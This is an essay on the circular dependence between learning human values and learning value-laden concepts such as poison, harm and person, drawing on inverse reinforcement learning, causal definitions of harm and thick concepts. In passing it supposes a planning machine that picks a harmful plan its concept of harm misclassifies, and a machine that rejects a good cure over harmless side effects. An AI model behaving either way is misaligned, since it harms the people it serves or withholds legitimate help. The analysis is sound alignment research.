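# The circular dependence between learning human values and learning value-laden concepts

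## The problem: values need concepts, and some concepts need values

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people value from their behaviour, words or feedback, so that programmers do not have to write the values in by hand. One difficulty looks circular. People's values are about things like harm, persons and poison, so a machine needs those concepts to represent the values. But where such concepts begin and end seems to depend on what people care about, in which case the machine would have to know the values before it could get the concepts right. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, have worried about this on and off since at least 2008. It is less clear whether the circularity prevents a machine from learning values or only complicates the process.

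Programmers could skip the inference if they could list the values, but mostly they cannot. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as an example: a good driver trades off several things, and it is hard to write down exactly how much weight each should get. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, link the approach to three principles of the computer scientist Stuart Russell: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

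A concept here is a way of sorting things, so someone with the concept "tree" can separate oaks from lamp posts. An agent's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to model the world. A chess program's ontology contains pieces and squares but not weather. A latent variable is a quantity in the model that the agent infers from observations but never observes directly. Most of what people think about is latent. The eye receives light and the ear receives vibrations, and people have to infer the trees, rocks and cars, as John Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem*. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world or each action, and it stands in for what an agent wants.

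### Inferring values from behaviour

The standard mathematical form of value learning is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. The inverse problem starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it. In the Bayesian version, which goes back to Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the machine begins with a prior P(R), a probability for each candidate reward function R before it has watched anyone. It then works out how probable the behaviour would be if R were what the person wanted, and updates:

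P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) P(R)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to"; dividing by a constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Calculating P(behaviour | R) requires a model of how people choose. The usual model assumes that people mostly do what is good for them but sometimes make mistakes. The probability that a person in situation s takes action a is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect from a if the person chooses well afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions.

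*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the appeal of the method with spinach. A machine that infers from dinners at home that a person dislikes spinach can predict what that person will do in a restaurant. We can show how the machine updates its estimate with some invented numbers. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that the person dislikes spinach and a 50% probability that they are indifferent to it. Someone who dislikes spinach leaves it on the plate 90% of the time, and someone indifferent leaves it 50% of the time. If the person leaves the spinach at four dinners in a row, the probability of dislike rises to about 91%.

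If the machine can sort food only by colour, the same four dinners make it confident that the person dislikes green food, and it will keep peas and limes off the shopping list. The formula works correctly, but it has no candidate about spinach to evaluate because the machine has no category for spinach.

In the classic methods, the designer supplies these categories. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of "known features" of the situation, so the machine learns only the weights. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on dungeon games in which the description of each state includes items such as "hasKey" and "doorLocked". A poor list of features can keep the machine from learning what a person values. Suppose the features of a drink are its colour, volume and temperature. A glass of water and a glass of vodka can then have identical features, so every candidate reward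 function gives them the same number. Under each candidate, the person is equally likely to pick either glass, so even a thousand picks of water in a row would leave the machine's probabilities at their prior values.

Newer methods rely less on hand-picked features. The method of Bajgar and colleagues can be trained on raw pixels, and a neural network forms its own description of what is on the screen. The designer no longer has to list the features, but the network's description may not match the categories of the person whose values the machine is meant to learn.

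Even an observer with a perfect vocabulary could not always infer an agent's values from its behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir describe an agent that keeps returning to one state, from which it moves at random to one of two other states or back to the same one. This behaviour is consistent with the agent valuing the state it returns to or either of the other two. Bajgar and colleagues note that this kind of ambiguity can remain even with unlimited observations.

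### The argument

The worry can now take the form of a short argument.

1. Human values are about things that human concepts pick out, so a machine needs the concepts in order to learn the values.
2. What people care about sets part of the boundary of some of these concepts, so a machine needs the values in order to learn those concepts.
3. So a machine can learn neither the values nor those concepts first.

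Call premise 1 the first dependency, premise 2 the second dependency, and the two together the circle.

The spinach and vodka examples give some reason to accept that values need concepts. Rane and colleagues go further and claim that what a person can value depends on the concepts that person is using at the time. If so, a machine that learns someone's values by watching them needs the concepts that person uses, including their simplifications and mistakes, rather than just any adequate set.

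The claim that concepts need values applies only to some concepts. A concept is value-laden if nobody could reliably draw its boundary without knowing what people care about. This definition follows *Value-laden*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. One of the entry's examples is a cure for cancer that must have no important side effects. A 5% rise in the hormone that stimulates the thyroid probably does not matter, but a 5% rise in serotonin that noticeably changes the patient's emotional state probably does. A machine could learn the concept "serotonin" from biology alone, but "important side effect" is value-laden, so a machine that measured both changes perfectly might still be unable to tell which was important.

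There is some psychological evidence that values affect concepts. In *The common effect of value on prioritized memory and category representation*, Knobe and Cushman report that how people represent a category depends on both how valuable and how frequent its members are. Some of this evidence concerns prototypes, the members people treat as typical. But the circular dependence requires values to change where the category ends, which is a stronger effect than changing which members seem typical.

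### The case of poison

"Poison" is a good test case because so much of its meaning is chemistry and physiology. In *Unnatural Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) first defines a fatal poison, approximately, as a substance that causes a human to die when given to them. But a ton of carrots dropped on someone's head is also fatal, so the definition has to mention disruption of the metabolism and reasonably small doses. (A reader replied under the post that enough water would still qualify.) An experiment would reveal the difference between hemlock and carrots even though it isn't visible, and so far the definition hardly depends on the experimenter's values.

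According to Yudkowsky, the word "fatal" depends on human values. He compares a poison that withers a kidney with one that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing in a hospital bed. Both destroy an organ, but people call the brain poison fatal and the kidney poison merely dangerous. He attributes this to people caring much more about brains than kidneys. However, a classifier built purely for prediction might well draw the same boundary, because losing a brain changes nearly everything an observer could predict about someone, while losing one kidney changes rather little.

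Arbital's example of vodka is harder to explain away. Two people can agree on all of ethanol's effects: it slows reactions, makes people talk more freely and, over years of heavy use, damages the liver. They can still disagree about whether vodka is a poison, because they disagree about which effects are bad and how bad they are. One may see talking more freely as the reason to drink, while the other sees it as the start of the damage. A machine meant to keep poison out of the punch could therefore memorise all of toxicology and still not know whether to remove the vodka.

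A stipulated definition of poison can be free of values, but that is because it leaves out the value that made people want the concept. Suppose we define a poison as anything that kills half of a group of rats at some fixed dose. A machine could learn that concept without knowing anything about human values. But the host who wants no poison in the punch is concerned about the guests, and would be just as unhappy about a substance that blinded them without killing anyone.

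A more promising reply is that the machine could learn what poison is by copying how people use the word. Perhaps it could, but people's labels already contain their judgements about which effects are bad, so the machine would learn something about values along with the concept. This would not refute the second dependency, but it would suggest that the dependency is less of an obstacle than the argument implies.

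How much of the concept is in dispute also matters. Almost anyone would call cyanide a poison, and a machine with only a rough idea of human values could classify it correctly. Most of the trouble comes from cases like vodka. Arbital focuses on cases of this sort that nobody thought to include among the training examples, where the answer depends on considerations that didn't arise in those examples. Someone who thinks such cases are few and minor will worry much less about the circularity than someone who expects a capable machine to run into them constantly.

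### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of this circular dependence tend to conflate a claim about definitions, a claim about the order of learning and a claim about motivation. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The definitional claim is that a full account of human values has to mention human concepts, and a full account of value-laden concepts has to mention human values. The vodka case supports this directly, as do most of the thought experiments in this literature. Work on thick concepts is also relevant. Thick concepts, such as "cruel", describe and evaluate at once, and philosophers have long argued over whether the description can be separated from the evaluation.

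According to step 3 of the argument, a machine cannot learn either the values or the value-laden concepts until it has the other. This does not follow from the definitional claim. If x = y/2 + 1 and y = x/2 + 1, each number depends on the other, yet both must equal 2, and a wrong first guess can still lead there. Starting from x = 0 gives y = 1, then x = 1.5, then y = 1.75, and so on towards 2. If instead the only rules are x = y and y = x, every number fits, so guessing cannot identify the right one. Concepts and values might resemble either pair of equations. Someone who never drinks vodka may think it is a poison, or that it is harmless but tastes foul. A machine that sees only the refusals cannot tell which, though other observations might distinguish the two.

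Researchers do not always describe this dependence carefully. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) write that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align values, which sounds like a strict order. Their 2023 paper also calls concept alignment a "prerequisite", but its method estimates a person's concepts and values together from the same behaviour. Most of the technical evidence bears on the learning-order claim. It includes mathematical results on identifiability (whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer) and experiments in which simulated agents or human volunteers infer someone's concepts and goals from the path that person takes. The skill of language models at sorting cases into "harmful" and "harmless" is also evidence about this claim.

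The motivation claim is that a machine that has learned both the concepts and the values will act on them. The circular dependence neither establishes this nor rules it out. Arbital gives the example of a machine that may predict exactly what a poison will do to a person and still have no preference against administering it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer can build in the link between learning values and acting on them by having the machine choose actions that score well on the reward function it has inferred. A language model that has learned human concepts and values from text need not contain such a link. If it labels every poison correctly, that is evidence about what a machine can learn and in what order, but evidence for the motivation claim has to come from what the model does when it can act.

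### Where the worry came from

Most of the early discussion took place on web forums. In 2008, Yudkowsky described "unnatural categories", whose boundaries depend sensitively on a person's exact values. The Arbital entry on "value-laden" concepts presents much the same idea. In *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015), Kaj Sotala treated concepts as tools for getting what one values. Wentworth (2020) described values as functions of the latent variables in a person's model of the world. In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* (2022), Robert Miles argued that people draw on their values when they extend a concept to a new situation. Rane and colleagues (2023) formally modeled the dependence of values on concepts and tested the model with human participants.

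## Thought experiments about the two dependencies

Most of the support for the two dependencies comes from imagined cases. A good case can show that people who agree on every physical fact would still draw a concept's boundary in different places, or that a value makes sense only within one person's picture of the world. Imagined cases can't show how often either happens, so it matters whether values shape the whole of a concept or only its edges.

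### Side effects and persons

Arbital's imagined cancer cure must have no important side effects. Arbital adds that even a machine with a rich language for describing biology, including words for the thyroid and serotonin, might need a long message in that language to learn exactly which changes are important. There are endless possible sets of preferences, each concerned with different variables, and nothing in the biology favours the human set.

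Suppose the machine tracks 1,000 features of the patient and people care about 50 of them. The rule "avoid any change" is one line long, however many features there are. The rule "avoid any change that people care about" requires the machine to know which 50, and specifying them takes about 280 bits, or the answers to 280 yes-or-no questions. Thresholds and interactions between features would add to that. Because of this difference, Arbital recommends telling the machine to minimise side effects of every kind and to check the remaining ones with a person. A machine that follows this advice may reject a good cure because of changes nobody would mind.

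The count assumes that the important features look like an arbitrary selection to the machine, but they may not. Serotonin matters here because it changes how the patient feels. A machine that predicts what patients do would probably have some variable for mood, and the single rule "changes in mood are important" would cover serotonin and many other chemicals. Someone would still have to tell the machine that mood matters and how large a change is too large, but that message is much shorter than a list of chemicals. The case therefore gives good support to the claim that biology alone doesn't reveal which side effects are important, but weaker support to the claim that the boundary must stay complicated.

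Arbital's second case concerns the concept "person". Some programmers who eat meat train a machine on their own use of the word. Their examples include nothing like a cryonically suspended brain, one preserved at a very low temperature in the hope of reviving it later. On many measures such a brain is more like a rock than like Alice, an ordinary person in the training examples, so the simplest category that fits the examples would probably exclude it, perhaps with great confidence. According to Arbital, anyone who wants to avoid harming sapient life has to presume the brain is a person until someone proves otherwise.

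Part of this disagreement could be about facts. If revival works, a stored brain resembles a patient under anaesthetic more than it resembles a rock, and a machine that predicts far enough ahead would detect this. To isolate the role of values, suppose everyone agrees that the chance of revival is 5%. They could still disagree about whether that is enough to make the brain a person now. Better prediction doesn't obviously help. A fertilised egg also has some chance of becoming someone who talks, so a category based on future behaviour might group it with the frozen brain, yet many people would want to protect only one of them. Such cases depend on considerations like potential and past identity, which aren't needed to tell Alice from a rock.

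A less familiar case from the same entry is an "adequate" simulation of a human brain. Brains are probably chaotic, so no simulation will reproduce the exact behaviour of the original, and people would settle for one that doesn't develop epilepsy or psychosis. On Arbital's analysis, "adequate" means that using the simulation is about as valuable as using the real brain. Unlike "person", "adequate" has no large set of clear members that a machine could learn by observation until someone says what the simulation is for.

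### Concepts as tools for getting rewards

Sotala gives a general reason to expect values to shape concepts. In reinforcement learning, the reward of a state is what the agent receives there, while its value is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards. A state with a reward of 0 can have a value of 5 if the agent can move from it to a state with a reward of 5. Suppose that an action in state s1 gives a reward, and that the agent can reach s1 by taking some action in any of the states s2 to s5. Sotala expects a creature in this world to form a single concept covering s2 to s5, because they are alike in the way that matters for getting the reward. The creature should also treat that concept as closer to s1 than to states many steps away.

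Sotala's evidence is a map of the internal representations of an Atari-playing agent that DeepMind described in 2015. Screens from the game Space Invaders that looked different but were about equally valuable lay close together on the map, while screens that looked alike but differed in value lay apart. This is weaker evidence about people than it may seem, because the agent learned only from the game's score and its representations served only to help estimate future score, so we should expect value to organise them. A commenter under Sotala's post made the similar point that the human cortex appears to learn from a mixture of reward and unsupervised learning, with unsupervised learning dominating near the senses.

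Sotala acknowledges that people seem to do unsupervised learning automatically, finding patterns in observations without any reward or labels. Curiosity also drives them to form concepts that summarise what they have seen. Sotala adds that people are curious about different subjects, so their rewards may guide even this process. But rewards could influence which subjects someone studies without influencing where they draw the boundaries between concepts. A beetle enthusiast and a bird enthusiast learn different concepts, but if they swapped hobbies, each would probably draw the same lines between species as the other had.

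Sotala's case of land ownership provides better support for the second dependency. Before aeroplanes, height hardly mattered to the idea of owning land. Once people could fly, they had to decide whether the owner of a field could forbid flights above it. Sotala guesses that they allowed high flights because a plane at sufficient height does the owner no harm, flying would be nearly impossible if pilots needed permission from everyone below, and nobody could have enforced a ban before radar. Some landowners presumably preferred a different answer because they cared more about controlling everything above their fields than about the convenience of travellers.

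A machine that had read every deed and lawsuit from before the age of flight might have found that the records fitted ownership up to the sky and ownership up to some modest height about equally well. To predict which definition people would choose, it would have needed information about how much they minded planes overhead and how much they wanted to travel. But people had owned, fenced and inherited land for a very long time without needing the answer. Sotala contrasts the case with children who discover that a glass's volume differs from its height. That discovery also splits a concept, but it rarely causes a crisis because few of the children's values depend on the distinction.

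### Two formal definitions of harm

"Harm" may be the concept a well-behaved machine needs most, and in 2022 two groups of researchers published mathematical definitions of it. Both use causal models, which list variables and give equations for how each one depends on others. A machine can use these equations to work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common philosophical account on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. They measure the harm done by an action a, in circumstances x and with outcome y, as

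h(a, x, y) = ∫ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)} dy*

Here ā is a default action for comparison, and y* is an outcome that could have followed from it. P is the probability that y* would have followed, given what actually happened. U is the affected person's utility function, which assigns a number to how good each result is for them. Taking the maximum with zero leaves out cases where the default would have been no better, so benefits don't cancel harms.

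Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The recovery rates are the same, but doctors prefer treatment 1. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is no treatment, then treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have lived.

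Even if the medical facts stay fixed, the expected harm changes with the default action and the utility function. Suppose clinical guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor does nothing. Doing nothing causes no harm if the default is no treatment, but its expected harm is 0.3 if the default is treatment 1, because 30% of patients would die untreated but live with the treatment. Now suppose treatment 1 leaves everyone it cures deaf, and a patient rates surviving deaf at 0.6. About 30% of patients would have survived untreated with their hearing and are now deaf, so the expected harm for this patient is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. That makes treatment 1 the more harmful of the two treatments for this patient, though its expected harm is still 0 for a patient who doesn't mind deafness.

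Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give a yes-or-no definition. An action x that leads to outcome o harms a person if there is some alternative action x′ and some outcome o′ such that

H1: u(o) < d

H2: x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′)

The function u gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and d is a default utility. "Causes" has a technical meaning that lets the user hold some facts fixed when imagining the alternative. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so simply comparing what happened with what would have happened shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. He would then have lived without the heart attack, and the definition counts the heart attack as harmful.

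The role of the default utility is clearest when two cases differ only in the default. Batman considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The waiter's utility is 0.6 with the tip and 0.5 without it. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, Beckers and colleagues suggest setting the default at the utility of receiving a tip, 0.6. The waiter ends up below that, so Batman has harmed the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is 0.5, so the first condition fails and there is no harm. Beckers and colleagues treat a gift of golf clubs the same way. Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the clubs, unless Robin is his long-serving caddy and has received a set every season.

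Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and they regard this as an advantage. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient through euthanasia may be using different defaults. The utility function must also be chosen. Beckers and colleagues suggest that if a parent refuses a child ice cream, we may want to judge the harm by the parent's idea of utility instead of the child's.

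The two groups disagree about whether the default should be an action or a utility. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient with a very rare and severe allergy to it. If the standard prescription is the default action, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives zero harm, because the doctor did what the default requires. That seems wrong, and a default utility avoids the problem. Richens and colleagues present two cases that have the same causal model with different labels. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob and thereby prevents a better thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob painlessly to save him from being tortured to death. People tend to see harm in the first case but not in the second. Richens and colleagues get both verdicts by letting the user choose which causal paths to count, which Beckers and colleagues say gives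 the user too much freedom. Both approaches require the user to make a choice that the causal facts don't settle.

Later formal work keeps the same inputs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how well an outsider can predict the harm an AI system will do, and its definition of causal harm takes a utility variable and a baseline decision as given. One could try to avoid these inputs by defining harm with a list of bad conditions. Richens and colleagues discuss an account on which harming someone means causing them pain, disease, disability, death or certain other bad conditions. They object that stealing half of someone's lottery winnings is harmful, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad condition. The list also resembles the rat-based definition of poison, because people chose its items based on what they care about.

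This suggests that values enter the definition of harm in a fairly orderly way, though it doesn't prove that a value-free definition is impossible. A machine could learn the causal model without knowing what anyone wants, and add the utility function and the default afterwards. If the utility function concerns outcomes like survival, hearing and money, it can be stated without the concept of harm, so this part isn't circular. The default may be. In their golf-club example, Richens and colleagues choose it by asking whether Alice has an ethical obligation to give Bob the clubs, as she would if she were a shop clerk and he had already paid. If our obligations consist partly in not harming people, we need a concept of harm to set the default. The default for tipping is easier to set, because a machine could count how often diners leave a tip.

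### Ghosts and the pointers problem

The first dependency runs in the other direction, from values to the concepts people use to state them. *The Pointers Problem*, by Wentworth, models a person as an agent that chooses the action a with the highest expected utility, E[u(Z) | a]. Z stands for the latent variables in the person's own model of the world, such as whether a stranger is happy, and the expectation also comes from that model. A machine built to help the person will have a different model with different variables, W. Even if the machine knows u, it needs a way to translate W into Z, because u takes Z as its input. Wentworth compares a machine without such a translation to a program that is supposed to imitate a text-search tool but has no access to text.

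The machine can't reliably avoid translation by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds, because people may miss things they care about. Wentworth imagines that in some of these worlds a genocide is quietly taking place in a remote country. People give a low rank to worlds whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, but in many other worlds they notice nothing wrong. The machine then wrongly concludes that people find genocide more acceptable when it goes unreported. Asking people to rank the machine's actions is not much better, since they can't foresee all the consequences and may lack the concepts to understand some of the actions. Wentworth's example is a premodern thinker considering genetic engineering. Observing behaviour also leaves gaps, because a person may care about the happiness of people whom none of their choices will ever affect,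 in which case the choices contain no information about how much they care.

The translation itself can fail, as it does for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts. If the machine adopts the person's model, it will make bad predictions, but if it uses its own, the quantity it should be increasing may not exist.

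One can object that the case is harmless, since without ghosts there is nobody to make happy. A reader who discussed the problem later pointed out that most of a person's values don't involve ghosts, so someone who stops believing in them will still protect their family. That seems right for a casual believer, but it is less convincing for someone whose reasons for honesty and hard work all concern the approval of dead ancestors. Such a person might not trust their first reaction to learning that ghosts don't exist, and might want help thinking about what to value next. Another reader added that a person who lights incense for ghosts could also be doing it to fit in, or because they like incense. The machine would have to decide how much of the practice to preserve.

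Ghosts are an extreme case, as Wentworth acknowledges. The concept "tree" matches a pattern found all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. Wentworth later developed this idea into a claim about a fixed stock of abstractions. Depression may lie between trees and ghosts. People talk about it as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. Suppose a machine tracks each problem separately and has no variable for depression. If a treatment restores a patient's sleep and appetite but not their interest in other people, whether their depression has improved seems to depend partly on which of these problems the patient minded most.

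A commenter under Wentworth's post argued more generally that people have preferences about how a machine's model should be matched to their own, so designers shouldn't impose a method from outside. If the machine comes to believe that the moon is made of cheese, a person who doesn't trust that belief has reason to object to plans based on it, even if the machine has learned their utility function perfectly. Wentworth replied that a general method for matching models probably exists, as long as it can report a failure in cases like ghosts instead of returning a wrong answer, but agreed that no way of handling those failures is obviously correct.

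The outcome of this exchange affects how circular the problem is. If the commenter is right, a machine needs some of a person's values to find the concepts used to state the rest, so the first dependency already contains the second. On Wentworth's view, predictive patterns are enough to match most concepts, and the machine needs the person's values only for the others.

### Masha's lunch

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that values depend on how a person divides up the world, even when everything in question exists. In the paper's example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and kept the rule against mixing meat and dairy. She is now an atheist who rejects the rule in both word and feeling. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than, say, "spicy or non-spicy?", and this can lead her to choose a different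 meal. Aronowitz thinks Masha still holds some of her old values because they survive in the way she divides her options.

In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that arrives at a certain time. To plan, an agent must attach expected rewards to situations and actions, so someone must first divide the world into situations and actions. This division is called a state space. It is different from a vocabulary, because a person can know what jai alai is and still plan a day without considering whether to play it. A machine with a complete list of Masha's concepts would therefore still need information about which ones she plans with. Rane and colleagues similarly tie a person's values to the concepts the person is using at the time.

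The obvious reply is that the division only reflects values that are located somewhere else. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents, such as one that somebody builds to escape from hedge mazes quickly. Its designer can score each simplified picture c of the maze as

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where VOR is the value of the representation, π_c is the best plan the agent can make using c, U is the expected utility of following that plan, and C is the cost of computing with c. An agent that has to find its way out may need only a floor plan. One that trims the hedges needs their length and height, and one that clears the paths needs the weights of the obstacles. This is a simple example of concepts depending on values, and there is nothing circular about it. The designer fixes the goal first and then works out the best way to represent the maze. Someone who saw only the representation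 could rule out some goals but usually couldn't identify a single one.

People's divisions also have other sources. Aronowitz cites an experiment in which people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when the direction of motion changed, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs. Old divisions also persist in memory, and rebuilding them every time a person's values changed would take a lot of effort. So an observer couldn't work out Masha's division from what she now finds rewarding, even though the division affects what she does. Aronowitz concludes that the division is part of her valuing and doesn't merely reflect it.

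The last step is open to doubt. Nobody could work out the French speakers' habit from their rewards either, but it would be strange to say that they value changes of direction. Masha's question could likewise be something that her rewards don't explain but that isn't part of her values. Aronowitz defends the step by arguing that the two views give different advice. Zaid has no interest in birds, but he picks up ways of planning that take them into account from spending time with his bird-loving brother. If these divisions are part of his values, he has some reason to start caring about birds explicitly; otherwise, he has just picked up a bad way of dividing his options. Aronowitz admits to being unsure whether the first verdict is intuitive.

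A machine built only to predict Masha's lunch needs to know how she divides her options, whichever view is correct. A machine built to help her has to choose between the views, because it must decide whether to keep offering her a choice between meat and dairy that she says she has given up. Aronowitz acknowledges that the argument doesn't apply to ideal agents. In some theories of ideal choice, dividing the options differently never changes how desirable any of them is.

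### When two outcomes count as different

Decision theorists face a similar problem when they test whether someone's preferences are consistent. The simplest test is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, but Maurice can explain them. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. If "home" and "home as a coward" count as different outcomes, his preferences are no longer inconsistent.

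This move is a problem because it always works. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) gives the example of Herb, who wants only a high return on his investments but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb looks irrational, but he too can make his preferences consistent by claiming that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes.

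A machine that infers preferences from choices would run into the same difficulty. Ten options form 45 pairs, which allow 2^45 possible patterns of choice. Only about one pattern in ten million is transitive, so assuming that a person is consistent rules out nearly all of them. But if the machine may treat an option as a new outcome whenever it is paired with a different alternative, every pattern counts as consistent and the assumption rules out none.

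Broome's solution, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), is to count two outcomes as different if and only if the difference between them could make it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may pass this test because it makes staying at home worse. The principle is harder to apply in other cases, such as Filipović's version of the story, in which Maurice would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. We have to know whether the silliness changes how good staying at home is before we can decide whether it creates a new outcome. Filipović argues that we can't know this until we know whether Maurice can rationally treat the two cases as different.

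*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) avoids Broome's principle by leaving the matter to the person choosing. On this view, standard decision theory assumes that the description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the agent, so the theory can't judge whether the description is legitimate. Mamou also discusses the philosopher James Dreier's suggestion to ask Maurice whether he cares about how staying at home relates to the particular alternative he turned down.

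The choice between these answers affects how strongly the case supports the second dependency. If what is relevant to Maurice determines the list of outcomes, a machine must learn something about his values before it can write the list. Under Broome's principle, the machine must learn which preferences are rational for anyone to have, and it could do that without learning anything about Maurice in particular. But it would need an account of rational preference, and Filipović doubts that anyone can supply one without either permitting too much or drawing arbitrary lines.

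### At the edges or throughout

A judgement can depend on values without changing much when the values change slightly. Both definitions of harm use a utility function for every verdict, even the obvious ones. Batman's heart attack counts as harmful only because he prefers being alive. But if the default is staying alive, every utility function that ranks life above death gives the same answer, so a machine with a very crude idea of what Batman wants would get it right. Even in the deafness case, the machine only has to know whether the patient thinks deafness removes more than a third of the value of surviving, because treatment 1 is more harmful than treatment 2 only if the patient thinks so.

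The concepts in these cases also differ in how much they depend on values. Without values, a machine would have nothing to learn about "important side effect" or "adequate simulation". "Person" and "land ownership" would keep most of their clear members, since values are needed mainly to decide new or unusual cases. "Harm" would keep its causal half. Clear cases can depend on values even when people agree about them. Nearly everyone would call death an important side effect because nearly everyone wants to live.

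Shared values of this sort can still be very useful to a machine. *SEAM* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate computer programs, counts an action as harmful if a careful human reader would judge that it harms the person it is for. It gives no theory of harm. Two people judged tasks based on 36 sampled rules, without being told which versions were harmful. They were unwilling to do the task in all 144 judgements of harmful versions, and willing in 71 of 72 judgements of harmless ones. The test's designers wanted tasks with clear answers, so we can't infer from this high agreement how people would judge frozen brains or missing tips. But it does suggest that human judgement can stand in for a definition in a fairly large set of cases.

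The same distinction applies to the dependence of values on concepts. All of a person's values are stated in that person's own terms, but this causes trouble only where those terms differ from the machine's. They may hardly differ for trees, but they differ completely for ghosts. Masha's case is about lunch, which shows that the problem can also arise in ordinary situations. Broome's problem affects every outcome in principle, because anyone can always describe an outcome more finely. In practice, most of the finer descriptions don't matter to anyone, and a coarse list of outcomes works until somebody like Maurice makes circular choices.

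The strength of this reassurance depends on how a machine comes across its cases. Someone sorting everyday examples will meet few that lie near a boundary, but a machine that searches for the best plan can end up selecting for mistakes. In the example of the unreported genocide, choosing the worlds that people rank highest favours those in which they have failed to notice something terrible. Suppose a machine's concept of harm is wrong about only 1% of 10,000 possible plans. If one of those 100 plans is harmful but the machine classifies it as harmless, and it scores highest on everything else the machine is trying to achieve, the machine will choose it every time.

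## Philosophical theory: when mutual dependence is harmless

Philosophers argued about both dependencies long before anyone tried to build a machine that learns values. In ethics, they asked whether someone could learn a word like "cruel" without understanding the values of the people who use it. In the philosophy of language, they asked how we can work out a stranger's beliefs and the meanings of the stranger's words when we need each to find the other. Several concluded that two things can depend on each other without trouble, but they gave different reasons, and only some of those reasons help a learner who starts with neither.

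### Learning "cruel" from outside

Thick concepts such as "cruel" both evaluate an act and describe it, while thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate it but leave open almost everything else about it. Someone who calls an act selfish usually condemns it, but the word applies only if the act involves putting oneself ahead of others. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985, thought that whether such a concept applies depends on how the world is, and that its applying often gives people reasons to act.

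John McDowell published the best-known argument about these concepts in 1981. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* reconstructs it, McDowell imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who doesn't understand the outlook behind it. If the concept were just a description plus an attitude, the outsider could learn the description, ignore the attitude, and classify new cases exactly as the insiders do. McDowell thinks no outsider could do this, and concludes that the concept can't be divided into the two.

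Many philosophers explain the outsider's failure with the claim, called shapelessness, that the instances of a thick concept need not have anything in common that we could state in purely descriptive terms. Bergqvist (2018) explains in *Moral Perception, Thick Concepts and Perspectivalism* that, on this view, what the instances share is evaluative. Cruel acts might include mocking someone's stammer, leaving a dog in a hot car and ignoring letters from a dying parent. These acts have different victims and involve different movements, or hardly any in the case of the letters.

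Cruelty can be shapeless and still depend on the descriptive facts. Rossi and Tappolet point out in *The Evolutionary Debunker Meets Sentimental Realism* that philosophers on most sides accept that two situations can't differ in value without differing in some natural respect. Suppose twenty yes-or-no features describe every act completely. Then there are about a million possible kinds of act, and a long enough list could record which of them are cruel. But a learner who has seen only a thousand kinds can't predict the rest unless the cruel ones resemble each other in some way the learner can detect. If shapelessness is true, only a learner who understands the evaluation can detect that resemblance.

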